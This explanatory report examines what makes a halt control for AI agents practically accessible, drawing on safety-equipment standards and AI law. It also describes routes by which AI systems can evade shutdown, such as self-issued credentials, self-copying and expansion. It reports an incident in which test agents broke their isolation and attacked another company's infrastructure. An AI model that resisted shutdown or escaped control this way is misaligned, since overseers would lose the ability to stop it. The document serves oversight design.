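# When an AI system's off-switch counts as practically accessible

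## Why an off-switch can exist and still be out of reach

An off-switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any means by which a person stops the system while it is running. Few are literal switches. A person may click a button in an app, type a command, end a process on a computer, revoke the passwords the system uses, or cut the electricity. The term *halt control* covers all of these. Halt controls matter more now because of *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as files, browsers and accounts. An agent that gets a fact wrong may delete the wrong folder, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake misinforms its user, who may still ignore it.

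Such a system usually has a *developer*, who builds the AI model or system, and a *deployer* (a bank, a hospital, a person at home), who puts it to use. Each has some of the halt controls, but often neither has all of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an operator can often stop an AI agent by disconnecting a model that runs on known equipment, revoking its permissions or shutting down the hardware. But relying on the off-switch assumes that people will notice the danger in time, that they can trace it to components within their reach, and that stopping those components won't create a worse hazard. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the switch works.

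### The model and the program around it

A language model only produces output. When asked to send an email, it writes a request as text, and no email is sent until a separate program reads that text and acts on it. The program is conventional software, and it holds the *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that open the mail account. In a real deployment, several programs usually do this work: one calls the model repeatedly and feeds it the results, connectors pass its requests to tools, and other services carry them out.

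The legal scholar Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect unless the program executes it. A person can therefore halt the program by revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection, whatever the model outputs. Typing a request to stop to the model is much weaker, because the model treats the request as one more piece of text to weigh alongside its task.

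This holds only while the control lies outside the program's own permissions. If the program can issue itself new credentials, or start a copy of itself on another machine, the model's output can reach the control. Whether the off-switch is accessible therefore has to be judged for a particular deployment, since the same model may be easy to halt in one product and hard to halt in another. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat autonomy as a property of the whole arrangement of model, tools, memory and supervision.

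Researchers use the word *corrigibility* for an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to leave the means for them intact. Designers cannot assume a system will have this disposition, because staying in operation helps with almost any task, and a system that is good at finding ways to finish tasks may find that avoiding shutdown is one of them. Formal results suggest that this incentive is hard to remove without making the system less useful. Corrigibility is also different from obeying anyone, since an agent that stops for any stranger who asks has a different fault. Placing a halt control outside the agent's permissions makes corrigibility less critical, because people can use the control whether or not the agent is corrigible.

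### Where a running system can be halted

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent, from the model down to the power supply. He leaves out the user interface, where most people would try first. The table regroups his six places and adds the user interface.

| Place | What a halt there does | What it may leave | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface (a stop button or typed command) | Asks the program to stop | Everything, if the request never takes effect | The user |
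| Host computer, where the program runs | Ends the program | A copy that starts again elsewhere | The user at home; otherwise the deployer or a cloud company |
| Credentials | Shuts the program out of an account | Work through other tools and accounts | The deployer |
| Connected services, such as mail or payments | Blocks further requests | Messages and orders already accepted | The deployer and the company that runs the service |
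| The developer's servers, where the model runs | Ends the supply of new output | The program, with instructions already issued | The developer |
| Power supply | Stops the machines on that supply | Machines elsewhere, and possibly corrupted logs | The data centre or the electricity company |

Perez also counts the processors as a site for interrupting an AI system. Export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips but do not stop a chip that is already running, and switches built into processors have only been proposed. Perez notes that his six sites omit another place where a system could be interrupted. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which should have been working in isolation, communicated through a shared store of software components that they had permission only to read. Interrupting that channel was another way to interrupt the agents.

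An ordinary user controls uncomfortably little of what is in the table. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that the most powerful AI systems people use on their phones run in corporate data centres, so turning off the phone does not turn off the AI. The page also argues that a smarter-than-human AI would escape before anyone noticed, but that is a forecast and much more contestable than the point about phones.

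### Four claims in one sentence

"The system has a kill switch" can mean that a halt control exists, that it works, that someone is allowed to use it, or that someone can use it in time. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

It is easy to show that an off-switch exists, since a button on the screen or a line in the manual is enough. Whether the switch works is an engineering question. If the button only sends the model a message asking it to stop, instructions already in the queue may run to the end. Whether the people present have permission to use the switch is a separate question. Perez imagines an agent that controls an oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. Someone elsewhere may have a working control, but the child doesn't, and the oven has no plain red button that anyone present could press.

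People can have a working off-switch and the right to use it but not enough time. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Distance can also be the obstacle, as when an owner sees on her phone that an agent on her computer at home is emptying her inbox, but she is too far away to use the control. People also sometimes don't use a control that is right beside them. In February 2026, riders in Massachusetts left an escalator's stop control untouched for more than twenty minutes while a man lay caught in the escalator.

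There is some evidence that controls fail for different reasons depending on the kind of harm. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis were coded as having no stop. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms (deepfakes and fraud, for example) was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that some practical means existed but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agents, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical capacity. Machine coding of incident reports gives rough proportions at best. Still, a reviewer who checks only whether the equipment works, or only who is in charge, will tend to miss the problem in one of these two groups.

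### Wiener's warning about speed

The worry about time predates today's AI systems. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised it in *Science* in May 1960, when computers played a fair amateur game of chess and could beat their own programmers at checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can always interfere, at any moment, with a machine they have made.

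Wiener argued that people act through feedback, observing the results of their actions and correcting them. To change a machine's course, a person therefore needs both the power to do so and the information that shows a change is needed. He compared lacking that information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. When a machine processes incoming data faster than people can, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

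In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the charm for stopping the broom in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it, even though the charm existed and worked. The danger depends on how fast the harm builds up compared with how fast anyone finds out, so it can also arise slowly. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner, who learns only from the unsold bottles that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

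Wiener's own remedy was to be sure that a machine has the right purpose if its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete. That is sound advice, but designers can also make the machine wait before an irreversible step. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, automatic limits can also act on a warning signal before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Wiener's point about speed still constrains any control that depends on a person to notice and decide.

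### What makes systems hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. His essay *Can't we just unplug it?* answers with six properties that make a system hard to shut down. He sets aside whether an AI would want to avoid shutdown. Most of the properties can arise without that motive, and some result from good engineering.

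An off-switch can be out of reach because of rapidity, when a system gains power or does harm too fast for anyone to react, or imperceptibility, when people fail to see the danger until late. Both reasons echo Wiener. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI ran the agents but at first did not know it had any reason to halt them. According to Perez, about 700 of the agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

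Robustness is the property that engineers produce on purpose. They treat a single point of failure as a serious defect and add spare machines so that a service survives the loss of any one, even when someone pulls out its power cable. An off-switch is a deliberate single point of failure, so a team that has removed every such point to make a service reliable has to put one back to keep control of it. Expansionism, Sourbut's word for replication and growth, makes a system harder to switch off because software copies easily and each copy also has to be found. Defence is whatever protects a system against attempts to disable it, from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal protection.

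The remaining property is dependence, which Sourbut expects to become a problem soonest. Once people rely on a system, emotionally or economically, unplugging it harms them, so they have reason to resist. Dependence also raises the question of who the "we" who would unplug the system are, because the people harmed by a shutdown may not be the people the system endangers. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem within a single organisation, which may keep both its legal authority and its physical access but still find a halt too damaging because it has no replacement for the system.

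Sourbut offers few remedies, and he calls faster shutdown mechanisms for servers and data centres perhaps a "minor palliative". That seems right for the threat he is discussing, AI whose power grows faster than society can respond. But such mechanisms are more useful for a single deployed agent, because a designer can measure and reduce both the delay between a warning and a halt and the number of copies that the halt has to reach.

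### A working definition

A halt control is *practically accessible* when the people who may need it can find, reach, operate and rely on it before the harm occurs, in the conditions of real use. This is a working definition, not a legal term. Those people can include a child in the kitchen as well as the administrator with the password. Timing is part of the definition because, as Wiener warned, a machine can act faster than the person watching it can respond. A test on an expert who is sitting at a desk and knows the test is coming is not enough to show that a control is accessible in real use.

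Six questions follow, and a control that fails on any one of them may be useless however well it does on the rest.

1. Coverage and cost: which parts of the system must the control stop, and can its users afford to stop them? The part that a given control does stop is its *span of control*.
2. Reach in time: can someone notice the trouble, decide, get to the control and bring the system to a halt within the *time budget*, the interval between the first sign of trouble and unacceptable harm?
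3. Recognition: do the people on the spot know the control for what it is, and will they use it?
4. Authority: who may stop the system, and can they do so without a delay that defeats the purpose or an opening for impostors?
5. The system's own conduct: does the AI system leave the control usable, either because it is disposed to or because it has no means of interfering?
6. Proof by test: has anyone shown all this on the system as deployed, with the people who would have to do it?

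## How safety-equipment standards define an accessible control

Regulators and standards bodies have had to decide how near and how easy to use safety equipment must be, including machine-tool controls, electrical switches, fire extinguishers and eyewashes. Their definitions differ because the dangers differ. Someone with acid in their eyes needs water within seconds, whereas an electrician who switches off a circuit for a repair can usually fetch a ladder first. These rules don't fit software exactly, but a designer of halt controls can borrow many of their distinctions.

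### The emergency stop on a machine

An *emergency stop* is a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard, usually by pressing a red, mushroom-shaped button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known by its number, ISO 13850, covers almost every machine. It leaves out those that people hold or operate by hand and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies.)

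ISO requires that a single press of the emergency stop end the machine's hazardous movements without further intervention and without creating new hazards. The emergency stop must be available and operational at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, though it must not interfere with other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

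Some products on sale do not meet the "at all times" requirement for emergency stops. In the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014), the EU's Machinery Working Group held that the flap stop, which some manufacturers fit to bench drills and other small machines, cannot serve as an emergency stop. A yellow flap with a red button covers the machine's start and stop contacts, and pressing the button pushes the flap against the stop. This works when the flap is down, but a user can leave it open, and then the button cannot press the stop.

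ISO also requires that people be able to press a stop control without first thinking through the consequences. The designer must therefore decide in advance how abruptly the machine stops and how much of it stops (the span of control). Few halt controls for AI systems would meet this requirement. For example, a bank employee who revokes an agent's credentials halfway through a batch of payments has to wonder which payments have gone out.

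ISO calls for an emergency stop at every operator control station, unless a risk assessment shows that one is unnecessary, and wherever else the assessment finds a need. Likely places include entrances, exits, loading areas and points where people have to intervene in the machine's work. The stops must be "directly accessible", and both the operator and "others who could need to actuate them", such as a colleague who sees a sleeve caught in the rollers, must be able to press them without danger. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide that reproduces these clauses, adds that workers need a stop near them during setup and maintenance as well as in normal running. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive tells manufacturers to keep controls outside danger zones but makes an exception for emergency stops, presumably because the person who most needs one may be inside.

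In safety-equipment standards, the recommended height for a hand-operated stop is between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor or platform. A button at 1.7 metres may still be awkward for someone sitting down. For controls in general, the European Commission asks manufacturers to consider operators' size, whether they stand or sit, and whether they wear gloves.

The button must be red and, as far as practicable, any background behind it must be yellow. Neither should carry text or symbols. People who have never seen a particular machine can then find its stop by colour alone, whatever language they read, provided nearly every machine follows the convention. According to IDEC, words that a worker can't read may cause a moment's hesitation, and a conspicuous arrow showing which way to twist the button to release it may look like an instruction for pressing it. IDEC gives no measurements for either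 effect, though both are plausible.

A button that is easy to press is also easy to press by accident. ISO prefers to prevent this by placing the stop away from where people pass, and then by changing its type, size or shape. A *shroud*, a raised collar around the button, should be used only when accidental presses remain a problem and no other measure is practicable. IDEC reports that editions of the standard before 2015 did not permit shrouds. In 2014 the EU working group had found shrouds mostly on mobile and construction machinery, where they also kept debris from jamming the button. It considered a full shroud unacceptable in principle, but said a manufacturer could show by testing that a particular one was suitable.

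Restarting a machine is deliberately harder than stopping it. The machine stays stopped until someone releases the button, and releasing the button must not restart it. The instructions must tell users to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the button before they release it. When several people work inside a danger zone, IDEC suggests that each person padlock the pressed button and keep the key, so that nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is still inside.

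Emergency stops and other safeguards, such as guards, are not substitutes for each other. The European Commission does not count pressure mats, light curtains or laser scanners as emergency stops, even though they interrupt a machine when someone comes too close. By the same reasoning, an automatic spending limit on an AI agent is valuable but does not give anyone a way to stop the agent.

### Wireless and detachable stations

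Robot programmers often carry a *teaching pendant*, a handheld control unit with an emergency stop. Some pendants can be unplugged from one robot and plugged into another, and others work by radio. An unplugged pendant is dangerous because its red button looks the same as a working one, so a worker may waste the only available seconds pressing it.

ISO's rule, as IDEC quotes it, has two parts. At least one emergency stop must stay permanently available on the machine itself, whatever happens to the portable unit. The manufacturer must also prevent people from confusing live and dead buttons by at least one of these measures:

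- the stop changes colour by lighting up when it is active;
- a cover closes automatically over an inactive stop, or, where that isn't practicable, people close a cover that stays attached to the unit;
- detached or wireless units have a proper place for storage.

The instructions must then state which measure the manufacturer chose and how it works.

The light is the stronger measure because it shows the worker the button's state when they need it, whereas storage helps only if the last user put the pendant away. ISO accepts either, but the light is the better choice for a designer who wants to do more than comply.

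### Doors, keys and ladders

According to EC&M's *Working Space Requirements for Elevated and Other Nonstandard Equipment Locations* (2026), the 2026 edition of the US National Electrical Code defines equipment as "accessible" if people can reach it to operate, renew or inspect it. Equipment is "readily accessible" only if they can do so quickly, without using tools (other than keys) or portable ladders, climbing over or under anything, or removing obstacles. The definition doesn't specify how quickly. Elsewhere, the code limits the height of switches to 6 feet 7 inches (2.0 metres), measured to the centre of the handle's grip at its highest position. This limit is about 30 centimetres above the top of ISO's range for emergency stops.

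The trade magazine Electrical Contractor explains that the 2014 edition added the wording about tools, so equipment behind a panel that people open with a screwdriver no longer qualified. Some readers then wondered whether a key was a tool, and the 2017 edition made an exception for keys. Lupacchino explains in *Code Quiz* (2019) that a panel in a locked electrical closet can therefore be readily accessible, because keys are a common way to control who uses electrical equipment. LeBlanc (2025), in *Moving Violations Video No. 349*, shows a circuit-breaker lock that comes off only with a screwdriver, so the installation fails. The exception for keys makes sense because, unlike a screw that delays everyone, a lock keeps out people who shouldn't touch the breaker.

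A locked switch can still be readily accessible as long as everyone who may need access has a key or combination available, according to OSHA (2004), a letter from the US workplace-safety regulator. The letter answered a question about whether a high-rise building could lock its disconnect switches in the "on" position. The switches were in electrical closets, and all the maintenance staff had keys. OSHA added that a switch might still not be readily accessible if there were several locks or keys.

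Definitions of "accessible" alone are less consistent. An OSHA construction rule defines equipment as accessible if it is not guarded by locked doors, elevation or other effective means. A switch in a locked closet could therefore be "readily accessible" under the electrical code but not "accessible" under the construction rule. A specification for an AI system that uses the term "readily accessible" should state which definition it means.

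The electrical code also makes exceptions for equipment that is awkward to place. It allows a switch to be high enough to need a ladder if the switch is beside the machine it serves. It lets workers use ropes, chains or sticks to operate disconnects on *busways*, which are overhead runs of power conductors. These exceptions are tolerable for maintenance, but a designer shouldn't apply them to a control that people need in an emergency.

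European machinery rules use similar phrases, again without figures. The Machinery Directive calls for emergency stops that are "quickly accessible". The European Commission explains that a split-second reaction may be crucial, so the requirement affects the type, number and location of the controls. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, lets a main power switch double as an emergency stop if it is "readily accessible to the operator" and of a suitable type. The working group treated that as an exception and preferred a normal emergency stop wherever possible. A new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) notes. It requires an "easily accessible" device for disconnecting a machine's battery but specifies no distance or time.

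### Rules that set a distance or a time

OSHA's *Portable fire extinguishers* requires employers to place extinguishers where employees can reach them readily and without risk of injury. For Class A fires, which involve ordinary materials such as wood and paper, employees must have to travel no more than 75 feet (22.9 metres) to an extinguisher. For Class B fires, which involve flammable liquids, the limit is 50 feet (15.2 metres) from the hazard area. These limits don't apply if the employer authorises only designated employees to use extinguishers and has everyone else in the area leave when the alarm sounds.

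OSHA requires training and upkeep as well as proximity. Employers who provide extinguishers for their employees must teach them the general principles of using one when they start work and at least once a year after that. Employers must also have the extinguishers visually inspected every month and provide equivalent protection while any are away for maintenance. Software teams could likewise provide an equivalent halt control when the the usual one is unavailable, as may happen for an afternoon while engineers replace the service behind it.

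The American standard for emergency eyewashes, ANSI Z358.1, requires that people be able to reach the eyewash within ten seconds, along an unobstructed path on the same level as the hazard, according to a summary by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025). Where workers handle strong acids or caustics, the eyewash should be immediately adjacent to the hazard, according to an OSHA letter on the 1998 edition reprinted in the plumbing magazine PHCPPros.

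Inspectors can measure feet more easily than seconds, so others have converted the ten-second limit into a distance. The Washington State Legislature's rule keeps the ten seconds and adds a note that the distance should be no more than 50 feet, while J. J. Keller takes ten seconds to mean about 55 feet. Both distances imply a brisk walk of at least 1.5 metres a second, which is a fast pace to expect of someone who can't see.

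OSHA (1992) is a letter responding to a complaint that a tap-mounted eyewash took two steps to operate, because the user had to turn on the tap and then activate the unit. OSHA replied that a testing laboratory had measured an average activation time of 0.78 seconds, so an inspector might also have to time it to document a violation. An average can hide a few very slow users, and the laboratory's testers may have been calmer than a worker with burning eyes. Still, OSHA was right to treat the delay as something to measure, since counting the steps does not show how long they take.

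The national fire code requires a fuel station's emergency shut-off to be between 20 and 100 feet (6 and 30 metres) from the pumps it serves, according to Wisconsin DATCP's *Reset of Emergency Electrical Disconnects* (2025), a state regulator's fact sheet. The shut-off has to be close enough for an attendant or customer to reach quickly, but far enough away that a fire at the pumps doesn't block it or endanger the person going to use it. If a station has several shut-offs, they must be interconnected so that nobody has to work out which one controls the burning pump.

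At a fuel station with no staff, only customers can stop the fuel. For such sites, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Emergency Disconnect Switches* requires a shut-off that is "readily accessible to the patrons" and at least one additional device within ready reach of each group of pumps on an island. The switches must carry the words "EMERGENCY FUEL SHUTOFF", whereas ISO prefers no text. The wording seems reasonable for drivers, who have no training and may not know the switch exists. The West Virginia State Fire Marshal requires posted operating instructions that tell users where the emergency controls are. Wisconsin restricts restarting by requiring that an outdoor stop either need a key to reset or be a breaker that only staff can reach.

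| Equipment and source | Who | Distance or height | Time | Effort | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine emergency stop: ISO, with clauses from IDEC | Operator and others who could need it | At control stations and where risk assessment shows a need; 0.6 to 1.7 m high | No figure | Single action | Direct access; shroud only as a last resort |
| Machine emergency stop, EU directive: European Commission | Depends on the number and positions of operators | Depends on the machine's size and layout | "Quickly" | No figure | Collar must not impair access |
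| Main switch as emergency stop, IEC 60204-1: European Commission | Operator | "Readily accessible", no figure | No figure | No figure | No separate rule |
| Electrical switch, US code: EC&M | Those who require ready access | Handle at most 2.0 m high, with exceptions | "Quickly" | No tools except keys, no climbing, no portable ladder | Nothing to remove |
| Fire extinguisher: OSHA | Employees, or designated employees only | 22.9 m at most; 15.2 m for flammable liquids | No figure | Yearly instruction | No risk of injury in getting to it |
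| Eyewash, ANSI Z358.1: J. J. Keller | Injured person | Same level as the hazard | 10 seconds | No figure | Clear path |
| Fuel shut-off: Wisconsin DATCP | Attendant or customer | 6 to 30 m away | "Quickly" | Staff-only reset outdoors | Fire must not block it |

### Measurements, obstacles and judgement

When a standard defines access by distance or time, two inspectors will usually agree on whether equipment complies. Measurement also identifies extinguishers that are too far away, even though their owners may regard them as close. But an extinguisher 20 metres away meets the distance rule even if it is behind a locked gate, so OSHA also requires ready access. A fixed limit also suits some hazards better than others. The shorter distance for flammable liquids and the "immediately adjacent" rule for strong acids account for harms that develop too quickly for the general limit.

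Definitions based on the absence of obstacles account for that locked gate, a panel that takes a screwdriver to open, and a pallet left in front of the panel. They barely address distance. A switch at the end of a long, clear corridor can be reached without tools or climbing, so only the word "quickly" in the electrical code's definition might exclude it. The definitions also assume that somebody has worked out who needs access. OSHA's lenient answer about locks depended on every member of the maintenance staff having a key. If a tenant might need to cut the power, the same lock could have been unacceptable.

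Risk assessment can deal with layouts that no committee foresaw, and it is the only one of these approaches that requires considering who else might need the control. But its results depend heavily on the assessor. A manufacturer that assesses its own machine may decide a second stop is unnecessary because that conclusion suits it, and no assessor can place a stop for an accident that nobody imagined. ISO limits the assessor's discretion by making a stop at every control station the default and requiring a reason for any departure from it.

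AI systems differ from one another at least as much as machines do, so most decisions about where halt controls go and who needs them have to be based on risk assessment. The assessment should still produce requirements that somebody else can check, such as a maximum time for each group to reach a control and a list of obstacles that must not block them.

### Menus, logins and chat commands

In software, the equivalent of distance is the time between deciding to stop the system and operating the control. For a home user, that may mean finding the phone, unlocking it, opening the app, closing an advertisement and searching a menu. Timing should start from where the person is likely to be. A developer who starts timing with the settings page already open misses most of these steps. Counting clicks is a poor substitute for timing, as with the two-step eyewash, because two quick clicks may be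 better than one button on a page that takes fifteen seconds to load. But ISO's single action is the better rule for the control people will try first, because every extra step gives a frightened person another chance to make a mistake, and an average time won't show that.

A login corresponds to a locked door. By OSHA's reasoning, it is acceptable if everyone who may need the control already has a working account. The key also has to be at hand, and a password stored in a vault with its own login adds a second lock. Requiring a password, then a code on a phone, then a manager's approval is very close to the multiple locks that OSHA warned about. Sessions also expire, so a control that was accessible during the inspection may require a new login during an incident. People without an account, such as the child alone with the overheating oven in Perez's example, cannot use the control at all.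 An arrangement modelled on fuel stations could help them by letting anyone at the device stop the system but only authorised people restart it.

The electrical code's test for tools also works rather well for AI agents. If a user can stop an agent only by opening a command line and ending the right process, the command line counts as a tool, like a screwdriver. An administrator who keeps a command line open all day may consider the control readily accessible, but a sales assistant watching the agent email the wrong customers cannot. Requiring a private network connection or a script on one engineer's laptop raises the same problem. Designers can ask whether each such step keeps out the wrong people, as a key does, or only slows everyone down.

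Obstacles on a screen come and go. A pop-up may cover the stop button, the agent's own output may push it out of view, or the button may stay visible in a window that no longer responds. Reviewers therefore need to check the control while the system is busy, and preferably while it is misbehaving, because these obstacles may not appear when it is idle.

A confirmation dialog guards a software button against accidental presses, as a shroud guards a physical one. For ordinary controls on keyboards and touch screens, the European Commission suggests that the software display the action and ask the operator to confirm it, as one way to avoid errors. A designer could easily apply that advice to a stop button, where it would conflict with the single action that ISO requires. Confirmation is better suited to starting, approving and restarting. If accidental halts are a nuisance, it still makes sense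 to follow ISO's order of remedies, first moving the stop button away from "Send" and changing its size or shape, then adding a dialog only if those measures fail and tests show that people can still stop the system fast enough. Making a mistaken halt easy to undo would also reduce the need for a dialog.

A stop button in a phone app is like a teaching pendant, the handheld controller used to program a robot. If the phone loses its connection, the button may still light up but do nothing. Following ISO's rule, the app should show whether the button is working, and the computer running the agent should have its own halt control. However, that rule depends on people being able to reach the machine. The owner whose agent emptied her inbox while she was out also needed a working portable stop, so a fixed control alone is not enough for agents that run unattended.

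Fuel stations' emergency switches must be a minimum distance from the pumps, because a fire can block a switch beside the pump. Similarly, a stop button inside an AI agent's own window may freeze along with the agent. Designers can keep that button for convenience and add a second control in a separate program, account or device that the same failure won't disable.

Typing "stop" into a chat fits these definitions worst, even though it seems as easy as pressing a button and needs no menu. A message that goes only to the model does not override anything. A chat command can meet ISO's criteria only if the surrounding program recognises the word and halts the agent without consulting the model. The command then works like an ordinary stop button, but the designer has to decide how the program handles misspellings such as "stopp" and messages in other languages, such as Portuguese.

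### Where the comparison breaks down

For electrical emergency stops on machines, the European Commission points to switches with *direct opening action*, in which the movement of the button forces the electrical contacts apart. A click on a screen only sends a message, which several programs may have to pass on before anything stops. Software therefore puts more steps between reaching the control and stopping the system, and a reviewer who times only how long it takes to reach the control misses part of the delay.

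A wall switch stays where it was installed, but a software update can move a stop button overnight, and the phone version of the software may never have had one. A monthly inspection suits a fire extinguisher, which stays in one place, but a stop button needs to be checked again whenever the interface changes.

Most of the physical rules rely on the fact that people close enough to be hurt by a machine are usually close enough to reach its stop. With an AI agent, the people who could be harmed and the people who can reach the stop may be entirely different. People who receive fraudulent emails from an agent, for example, have no stop button and may not know that an AI system is involved. ISO's phrase about others who could need to use the stop covers a limited group in a workshop but could include anyone on the internet. A designer cannot simply give all of them access. Factory walls keep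 out most people who might misuse the stop buttons, but a public web address for stopping a company's agents would be available to its competitors.

The eyewash rule's ten-second limit is sensible for getting water to an injured eye, but it doesn't carry over to AI agents. An agent can delete many files in ten seconds, or spend ten minutes on a draft that harms nobody. Designers can borrow the rule's form, which specifies the user (the injured person), a clear path and a maximum delay, but they have to work out the delay from what the agent can do before someone stops it.

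## What AI law asks of a halt control

AI laws set almost no measurable requirements for halt controls, whereas safety-equipment standards often specify details such as the height of a button or the seconds it takes to reach an eyewash. AI laws that mention stopping a system usually require that a stop control exist, or let someone order the system stopped, without requiring that a person be able to reach the control in time.

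Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He looked for three kinds of binding requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build systems that can be halted. Only seven instruments contain any. Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so his count omits some powers to stop particular machines. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and India had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

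Four of the seven laws provide a way to stop something other than the AI system itself. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, gives a company 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU AI Act, one of Korea's two laws and Vietnam's AI law provide a way to stop a system in operation.

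Companies' voluntary policies don't fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding a dangerous model, but Perez found no commitment in their frameworks to build a way to interrupt one that is already running. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closer by telling developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step takes to reach every endpoint.

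### The EU's "stop" button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It requires that human overseers be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define *safe state*, so this report uses a working definition, which is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm by what it does or by what it has left undone.

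The stop must therefore exist, and it must work well enough to leave the system safe. Article 14 also partly requires that someone can reach it. A provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market, usually its developer) does not comply if only its own engineers can use the stop, because the deployer's overseers must be able to use it. But the article doesn't limit how much time or effort using the stop may take. It also covers only the people whom the deployer has assigned to oversight, so a ward nurse without that role who sees a hospital's system going wrong has no right under the article to a stop control.

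Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must assess in the technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs and describe them in the instructions for use. Those documents are a good place to include details that the Act omits, such as who can operate the stop, how long it takes, and what condition it leaves the system in. If the provider does not supply missing documentation, a national authority can have the system recalled. But Perez points out that no authority may press the stop or order an overseer to press it.

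Article 26(5) covers the decision to stop a system, and Article 14 covers the means. A deployer with reason to think a system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions must "suspend the use of that system" and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer gets no independent way to discover a risk. The suspension covers only the deployer's own use, so the same system may keep running for every other customer. A deployer that sells a system under its own name or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties, although the company that trained the model may be the only one able to halt it.

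The Act gives a provider up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two in certain other cases. An authority that finds a system non-compliant may give the operator up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. These periods are reasonable for a defective product but far too long for an agent that is emptying a bank account.

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on which these systems are built. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to general-purpose models. It governs whether a model stays on the market but does not require a control that interrupts a running copy.

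Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Designers building such systems now still have good reason to treat Article 14 as a minimum, because a stop is harder to add once customers depend on the product.

### Emergency shutdown in Korea, Vietnam and China

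Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lists emergency shutdown among the protective measures that the science minister may recommend to developers and providers. The head of any central government agency may also request that a developer, provider or user activate emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

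Korean officials can require people to use a control that the Act only recommends building. A company that never built one might well plead good cause for not complying. The trigger is better designed than most, because officials can act before anyone is hurt and without waiting for the company to admit a problem. But Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, since it is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to exercise it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

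Perez considers the allocation of responsibility in Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, the most complete of any national law he surveyed. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies may order a temporary suspension. Suspending a system depends on a working halt control, but the duty does not require one to be in place beforehand. The duty also generally applies only after a serious incident, although officials may ask for older systems, which have a transitional period to comply, to be suspended because of risk alone.

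China's rules mostly concern services and their content. For example, regulators can suspend a generative AI service whose provider refuses to correct illegal output. The 2026 measures on human-like AI services also require a provider that stops its service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records, a requirement Perez found in no other instrument in force. Investigators need those records to work out what happened, and a hurried halt can destroy them.

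### California's vetoed "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to maintain the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. That definition specifies what a shutdown must cover more clearly than any law in force. It excluded copies that other people had downloaded and modified. In some circumstances, the bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability.

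The bill would also have required developers to write down in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked the developers' safety measures, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill would therefore have required a shutdown capability and given outsiders some chance to find out whether it worked. Its only standard for how accessible the control had to be was the word "promptly", and it left the control with the developer and the cluster operators.

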